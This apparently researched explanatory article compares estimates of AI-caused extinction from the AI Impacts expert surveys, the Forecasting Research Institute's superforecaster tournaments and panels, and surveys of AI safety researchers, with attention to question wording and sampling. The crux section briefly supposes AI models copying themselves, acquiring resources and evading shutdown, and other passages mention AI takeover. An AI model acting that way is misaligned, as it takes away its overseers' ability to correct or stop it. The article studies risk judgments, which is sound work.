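# How AI researchers' extinction odds compare with those of superforecasters and AI safety researchers

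## What AI researchers were asked about extinction, and what they answered

The median AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad at about 5%. Superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years, have put it at well under 1%. AI safety researchers, who study the risks of advanced AI, tend to put it between 10% and 30%.

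Nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction from past cases, because there are none. All of these figures are therefore judgments, and their worth depends on who gave them and the exact question each person was asked.

Most of the figures are medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5%, but the one high answer raises the mean (the ordinary average) to about 15%. Answers about AI risk usually follow this pattern, with many low numbers and a few very high ones.

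Extinction here means the end of the human species, though the organisers of one forecasting tournament defined it as a population below 5,000. Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. People who survey AI researchers often combine the two, so their results are an upper limit on the odds the same respondents would give for extinction alone.

### One question, three samples

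The 5% comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with colleagues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and four co-authors published the first round in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Their 352 respondents had all recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity: "extremely good", on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%.

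AI Impacts asked new samples the same question in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025, reports both sets of results.

| Year | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Median for "extremely good" | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 20% | 5% |
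| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 (559 on this question) | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | the same two and four others | 2,778 (2,704 on this question) | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The median was 5% in three separate samples, two from before ChatGPT and one from after, so it is not a fluke of a single sample. This is much weaker evidence that opinion stayed the same. People answer questions like this in round numbers, so the median can only move from one popular answer to another, and it can stay at 5% while many answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

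### Asking about extinction directly

"Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" is a loose category, and a respondent could reasonably put a lasting worldwide dictatorship in it. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the wording ambiguous in retrospect and reported on two more explicit questions. AI Impacts added a third in 2023. Each began "What probability do you put on" and contained the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only the cause or the time limit changed. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave these results for 2023:

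| Words that set the version apart | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing", with "within the next 100 years" at the end | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In 2022, AI Impacts had asked about 150 people each of the first two versions, and the medians were the same as in the later survey and the means nearly the same (15.7% and 20.5%). Individual answers vary widely. On the first version, the mean is three times the median and the middle half of the answers covers 19 percentage points, so "5%" is a poor guess at what any particular researcher believes. Adding a 100-year limit hardly lowers the answers. Perhaps the people who worry expect a disaster within that time, or perhaps respondents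 give little thought to time horizons.

The median answer was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances in general, although the first is one form of the second and so cannot be likelier. No individual contradicted themselves, because each respondent saw only one version of the question. Grace suggested in 2022 that the whole explanation might be that different people answered each version and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 answers are consistent with this. On the general question, 47% of people answered 10% or above, so the middle respondent fell just below that group, and since almost nobody picks 7% or 8%, the median was 5%. On the loss-of-control question, 51% answered 10% or above, and that difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median to 10%.

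Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The means differ in the same direction in both years, and the 2023 gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, which random assignment alone would rarely produce. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to picture. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people rate a detailed story as more likely than the broader event that includes it.

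Nearly everyone who answered one of these versions had also answered the five-way question, where the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%. One would expect that number to be the higher one, because "extremely bad" is the broader category and the five-way question assumed HLMI. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes seems to lower the probability people give the worst one.

These results are the basis for the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median answer to the question about loss of control was 10%, so at least half of the 162 people who were asked it answered 10% or more. In 2023, the share answering at least 10% ranged from 37.8% on the five-way question to 51.4% on the loss-of-control question. The claim is therefore accurate for the loss-of-control wording but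 too high for the others. It also omits the 25% of respondents in 2022 who gave an extremely bad outcome no chance.

Respondents were considering a wider set of outcomes than the word "extinction" suggests. Grace acknowledges this in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, where she writes that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, because several respondents wrote in other outcomes and, in her experience, AI researchers more often voice concern about things other than extinction. The 5% and a forecast of extinction alone therefore refer to different events.

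### Who answered, and who didn't

The best argument for giving these numbers weight is that the sample is large and nobody picked its members for their views on risk. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to some 20,000 people, every author from six leading venues whose address it could find. Those who replied know how the systems work and have watched the field's progress from inside. Only 10.3% reported having given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the explicit questions, the median was 5% in both industry and academia. It was also 5% among people who had studied in North America or Europe, but 10% among those who had studied in Asia.

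Grace and colleagues acknowledge that technical knowledge is of limited use in making these forecasts. Their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and publishing a paper at NeurIPS doesn't show that a researcher has studied how a technology might cause a catastrophe.

Critics more often object that about 85% of the people invited did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones, the median is too high. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she guessed that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI and ethics.

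AI Impacts tried to limit response bias and check for it. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, and the team sent at least four reminders. The team then looked up public details for 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Mitchell was partly right about who replies, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. People in industry and women were also underrepresented. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations. The figure was lower, at 48%, among people with 20 or more years in their field.

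Grace's strongest reply is that people with no evident motive to take part gave the same median answer as the whole sample. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of such machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 9% among those who had thought about them a lot. Grace adds that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so large numbers cannot have quit on reaching the extinction questions. This second argument holds only for 2023, because just 73% finished in 2022, the year the 48% figure comes from.

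It is unclear whether people skipped the survey because they find the whole subject silly. In 2024, AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons and got twelve answers, too few to learn much from. Two mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

If 48% of the majority who did not reply in 2023 would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of those who did reply, the median for everyone invited would have been below 5%. A ten-point gap between the two groups is quite possible, and comparing their citation counts would not reveal it. For the true median in 2022 to have been zero, about 55% of non-respondents would have had to answer 0%, more than twice the rate among respondents. Non-response could well have raised the median from 2% or 3% to 5%, but it seems unlikely to have raised it from the superforecasters' level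 of a fraction of 1%.

In an independent 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 2,652 they contacted, 524 took part. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, which is consistent with the result above.

### Framing and funding

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will one day exist, which not every AI researcher accepts.

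He is right about the logic of the HLMI question. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever arriving, and gives extinction a 10% chance if it does, believes the risk is 5% but would have had to answer 10%. But the explicit extinction questions don't assume that HLMI arrives, and their medians are no lower and their means are higher, so that assumption probably wasn't the main reason for the 5% median. As for the doom-laden perspective, AI Impacts notes that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example.

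Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions invite speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. The loss-of-control version does outline one, and people who got it gave higher answers, even though a more specific event should have received a lower number.

Dietterich also doubts that the respondents did anything like a careful risk analysis, and the survey's defenders answer this objection least well. AI Impacts estimated that the whole questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. People unused to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly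 a million times lower than those given under the ordinary wording.

Grace answers that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. She also points out that many respondents gave 10% or much more, and they can hardly all have meant something minuscule. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, but a sceptic could reply that nobody has tried the "1 in X" format on AI researchers. Grace recommends treating the results as rough estimates. She thinks their main use is to refute the idea that people who work in AI are confident it is safe, and for that purpose it matters little whether the true median is 5% or 2%.

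The funding objection is easier to answer. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Open Philanthropy backs effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and counts AI among the threats to humanity's existence. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to respondents. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce bias for a funder. The questions and anonymised data are public, so critics can check the analysis. Funders do influence which surveys exist, and without these funders the extinction question would probably get less attention, but that gives no reason to think respondents overstated their estimates.

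### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and 3% named existential risk. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

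The response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts, so the sample is open to the same doubts as ESPAI's and more. Even if the 3% is exactly right, it doesn't contradict a median of 5%, because naming your greatest worry and estimating a probability are different tasks. A researcher who thinks it nearly certain that AI will spread falsehoods widely, and gives extinction a 1-in-20 chance, may well name the falsehoods. ESPAI's respondents have similar priorities. Of 1,345 people who rated eleven scenarios in 2023, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.

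Still, one might expect people who believe there is a 1-in-20 chance of the end of humanity to mention it first, since it would be the most important fact about AI. Perhaps, like other people, they don't worry in proportion to probability times harm. Or perhaps they produced the 5% on request, without much conviction. Other ESPAI answers give mixed evidence of how concerned they are. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 54% rated the problem of advanced AI doing exactly what people ask for, rather than what they want, as very important or among the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think that working on this problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

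All of these answers are getting old. AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026. Opinion seems to have moved since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, though the question did not offer stopping as an option.

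## The tournament between superforecasters and AI experts

The best-known superforecaster estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. A typical respondent spent about 15 minutes on ESPAI. XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They wrote out their reasons, argued with people who disagreed and could win money for doing it well. Forecasting ended on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

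### Who took part, and what they did

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, swaps these two numbers, but the same write-up shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. FRI's full report on the tournament lists 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 each on biological and nuclear risks, and 9 on climate.

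FRI looked for experts at organisations that work on existential risk, in university departments and in company laboratories. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose the applicants with the most expertise. The experts were willing to spend months debating existential risk, and many already worked on the subject. About 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours on it in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters, and 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The XPT's AI experts therefore probably fall somewhere between ordinary AI researchers and AI safety researchers.

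The tournament had 59 questions. Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI next put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with other experts, to compare reasons online and revise their forecasts. It then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Towards the end, the teams wrote summaries of their arguments and read those of other teams.

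FRI paid forecasters for accuracy. For questions that resolve by 2030, it used an ordinary scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. It used a different method for later questions. It also gave prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better, which gave anyone with a good argument a motive to share it.

### How to score a forecast about 2100

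Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, and no one could ever receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction. FRI instead scored participants on intersubjective accuracy, meaning how well they predicted other forecasters' answers. In this method, which forecasters call reciprocal scoring, participants gave their own probability on each long-run question and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer their predictions were to those groups' answers.

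Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The hope is that if everyone else is trying to work out the right answer, the best way to predict theirs is to work it out yourself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal or ordinary scoring, and the two groups were equally accurate and both beat a control group. This supports the method, but it doesn't show that it works for events many decades away. If all the forecasters share a mistake about the distant future, reciprocal scoring will reward them for it.

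In the XPT, the people who were best at predicting others gave lower odds of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar gives these medians for AI:

| Group | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Best fifth of superforecasters at predicting others (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% | 1.82% |
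| AI domain experts (29 on extinction, 30 on catastrophe) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
| Best fifth of AI domain experts at predicting others (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% | 3% |

Extinction here means a population below 5,000, and catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years.

The five AI experts who best predicted other participants' views put the probability of extinction at 0.24%, below the typical superforecaster's estimate, but five people are too few to support a strong conclusion. Superforecasters as a group predicted others' views better than experts did, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, and knowing each other's opinions is no evidence of insight into 2100. The two groups were about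 equally good at predicting experts' views, so it is hard to argue that superforecasters had no idea what the experts believed.

### What the gap consists of

The AI experts' median for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe is nearly six times as high. Some of this gap has little to do with AI. Nuclear experts put the odds of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For all causes combined, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of catastrophe, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes, people who gave high odds for AI tended to give high odds for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. The disagreement about AI was the largest in percentage points, but experts on other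 dangers also gave higher odds than superforecasters did.

Part of the gap also comes from different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something comparably transformative, arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for 2200 was 3%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% for 2100 and was 7% for 2200. The experts' median for 2100 was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, while for 2200 it was a little over twice as high.

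This makes the usual comparison with ESPAI look rather unfair. ESPAI's five-way question also assumed advanced AI and set no time limit, so the closest superforecaster figure to its 5% is the 3%. For the 0.38% forecast, AI had to arrive and then kill nearly everyone before 2100. The match is still loose, since the XPT follow-up specified a date for AGI and asked only about extinction.

The superforecasters still thought AI risk was important. When FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, the superforecasters and the experts each gave AI the largest share.

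### Why the debate changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with money offered for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views. Even among the most active participants, few changed their minds.

Several participants blamed the quality of the debate. One, commenting on FRI's announcement, thought most notes seemed hastily written and recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time interest in the question had faded. That participant's team had about a dozen members, mostly under anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could ever work for such a debate and wished for calls. During the tournament, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, so in many discussions there can't have been many experts left to persuade anyone.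 Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He met only some of the participants, and FRI's report says the experts included well-published AI researchers, but a superforecaster who never met one had little reason to defer to the experts.

If poor engagement kept the two sides apart, a better debate should have brought them together. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. FRI recruited eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers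 who knew about AI, starting from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

The sceptics read the main arguments for AI risk and questioned specialists from places such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

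The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Billions of people living permanently under machine control would not count, although ESPAI's explicit extinction questions include that outcome. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive, and so fall outside the definition.

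After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had gone from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the response of governments and the public to the newly released GPT-4, not anything a sceptic had told them. In a final survey, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, at least among these 22 people. FRI had chosen them for disagreeing strongly, so we can't infer from how little they changed their minds how a typical AI researcher would respond to 80 hours of argument.

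### The search for a question that would settle it

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers should change people's forecasts for 2100. They tested the most promising ones, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For each one, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. Together with their overall estimate of catastrophe, these determine the probability if the event doesn't happen. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it does. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7% if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. A good crux has an uncertain answer that would change her estimate a lot.

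One of the best questions, almost identical to Alice's, was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. A sceptic who saw it happen would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

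The 250 ideas yielded little, but some of that shortfall was inevitable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already averages out to 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about each event separately, so nobody knows how far several events together would have moved people's forecasts.

Many events that people argue about in public would barely change either group's forecasts. The median member of each group would not have changed their forecast if the American economy grew by 4% a year, or if AI systems had to be tested before release. If AI began solving novel mathematical problems, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant would put it at 20%. Impressive progress alone would not settle the disagreement, because most sceptics already expected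 very capable AI at some point.

For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. That would not change the sceptics' estimate, but they would raise it to 1% if the median XPT superforecaster's estimate reached 5%. Deferring to people whose judgment you trust is reasonable, but it makes each side's eleven forecasts less independent than they appear.

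### What the two sides really disagreed about

Both groups expected AI to exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, the sceptics with 90% probability and the concerned group with 88%. They disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%.

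The sceptics thought that killing everyone is extremely hard, that many separate things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that people would react to early signs of danger. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only a little of the gap, because when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was still 1% and the other group's was 32%.

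The dispute rested on a disagreement about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long, untested theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something unprecedented, and they were more willing to follow a chain of reasoning to an alarming conclusion. No event before 2030 can easily settle which approach is better. Some sceptics also disliked being called sceptics, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

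### Where the two groups stand in 2026

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists alongside superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, which ran in April and May. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, five years later than the experts did, but they no longer expect slower progress than the experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. To count as AGI in LEAP, a system must outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Superforecasters expect AI to be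 able to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, and experts expect this in 2030.

Wave 8 also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much.

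*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of Wave 9, which covered catastrophe again in May and June 2026. If AI progresses slowly to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives a 2% chance that it causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. If progress is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 10%. For a catastrophe by 2050, the medians are 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one, and for one by 2030 they are 0.08% and 1%.

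FRI's written findings give those medians for experts only, but they compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters were the most pessimistic, giving it a 70% chance, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

The gap between superforecasters and AI experts has closed or slightly reversed on how soon AI will become powerful and whether it will do serious harm, but the change is harder to judge for catastrophe. AI experts in the XPT gave a single overall probability of 12%. LEAP's panel, a different and broader group, gave two probabilities that assumed a particular pace of progress, both below 12%. If superforecasters still held their 2022 figure of about 2%, the gap would be smaller, mostly because the expert figure is lower. But superforecasters now expect AGI fairly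 soon, and in 2022 they said that AGI by 2070 would more than quadruple their odds of extinction by 2100. By that reasoning, their extinction figure should have risen, though to no more than about 1%. LEAP's catastrophe questions don't cover extinction, so the answers can't confirm that rise.

### Why one might side with the superforecasters

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reviews the tournament that first identified superforecasters, who were the most accurate 2% of its forecasters. They typically stayed in the top 2% in later rounds, which luck would not explain. They were also more open-minded than other forecasters and spent more time deliberating and revising their forecasts.

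Practice with small probabilities is especially useful here because it is unclear whether ESPAI's respondents meant their 5% literally. The XPT superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, which is too small to come from picking a round percentage.

They also tend to begin with base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Predictions that a new technology will soon transform or end the world have a poor record, and a scenario that needs ten steps is less likely than any one of them. Critics can fairly answer that no base rate exists for creating something cleverer than ourselves, but that is a reason to be unsure and does not by itself justify an estimate of 20%.

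Motive may also affect the forecasts. People who believe that AI may kill everyone are more likely to go into AI safety, and once they have built a career there, they would find it awkward to conclude that the danger is slight. People who build AI for a living are tempted to play the danger down. Most superforecasters have neither motive, but they have a reputation for sober judgment to protect, so they may be embarrassed to make a dramatic forecast.

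The superforecasters' track record would be more convincing if it covered questions like extinction from AI. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions no more than two years ahead. A commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that other forecasters with excellent records, such as the group Samotsvety, have given AI much higher odds of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

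## The higher estimates of AI safety researchers

FRI chose the concerned participants in its second project because they disagreed with the sceptics, so their estimates can't be taken to represent AI safety researchers as a whole. Three larger surveys, from 2020, 2021 and 2026, produced median estimates between 10% and 30%, but none of their questions covered extinction alone.

### Three surveys of the field

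In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations working on AI safety and governance (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They got 75 replies (56%), so non-response is less of a worry than in ESPAI. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

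The survey defined an existential catastrophe as the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. It counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. An outcome in which people survived, even comfortably, would therefore count if they had wasted most of what AI made possible. One reader pointed out that the definition also covers a nuclear war that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but didn't know whether respondents had understood this.

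Most of the survey was about how a catastrophe would happen. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals and humans lose some or all of their influence over the future, leaving the other half for war, misuse and other causes. When respondents assumed that people from effective altruism and related movements would do no further work on AI safety, their median estimate of the risk rose from 10% to 25%. They evidently expected that work, some of it their own, to eliminate more than half of the risk.

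In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI, surveyed about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and similar places, and 44 (38%) replied. He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of each of two causes. The median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. One respondent found the wording confusing, because a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than the best one possible.

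Bensinger, who worked in the field himself, had once predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question. Among respondents who named one of those organisations and worked on safety or strategy, 11 out of 19 (58%) did, so he had overestimated how worried they were.

The most recent survey covers people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. In February, 59 of them answered a question about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25%, and half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as ESPAI's median.

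The summit question did not mention AI. Most attendees were probably thinking of it, but their answers could also include the risk from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One respondent cited nuclear war as an example of where most of the danger lay. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The 25% is therefore an upper limit on what the median attendee would have said about extinction from AI.

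| Survey | Event | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Existential catastrophe that better decisions about AI would have avoided, at any time | 75 of 135 | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, May 2021, first question | Drastic loss of future value from too little technical safety research | 44 of about 117 | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, May 2021, second question | Drastic loss of future value from AI not doing what its deployers intended | the same 44 | 30% | about 40% |
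| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

### Why narrower questions drew higher answers

The 2020 definition covered many outcomes, including an AI system ruining the future by not doing what its deployers intended. The broader event must be at least as likely as this narrower one, yet the median estimate was 10% for the broader event and 30% for the narrower one. When Bensinger published his results, the organisers of both surveys and several readers tried to explain the discrepancy.

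Part of the gap arises because different people answered the two surveys. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, but only 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey, which also went to more small groups and to organisations that do not mainly work on advanced AI. The MIRI staff's median answer to Bensinger's second question was 70%. But the median among his respondents from other named organisations was still 26%, so the MIRI staff can't account for most of the gap.

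Bensinger suspected that the answer format contributed to the difference between the two surveys. His let people write any number, while the 2020 survey listed fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. One of the 2020 organisers thought that a future "drastically less" valuable than it might have been sounds likelier than an existential catastrophe, and that some people may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the definition. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he thought the risk was high, and adjusted their answers towards his. With so few replies, chance could have contributed too.

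Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. But two surveys of overlapping groups, taken nine months apart, differed by a factor of three, in the opposite direction from the one expected. ESPAI's 5% and the 2020 survey's 10% differ by only a factor of two, so the gap between them is not strong evidence of a real difference.

### The Delphi study's catastrophes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, recruited by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the participants who knew about it gave probabilities, adding up to 100%,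 for five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

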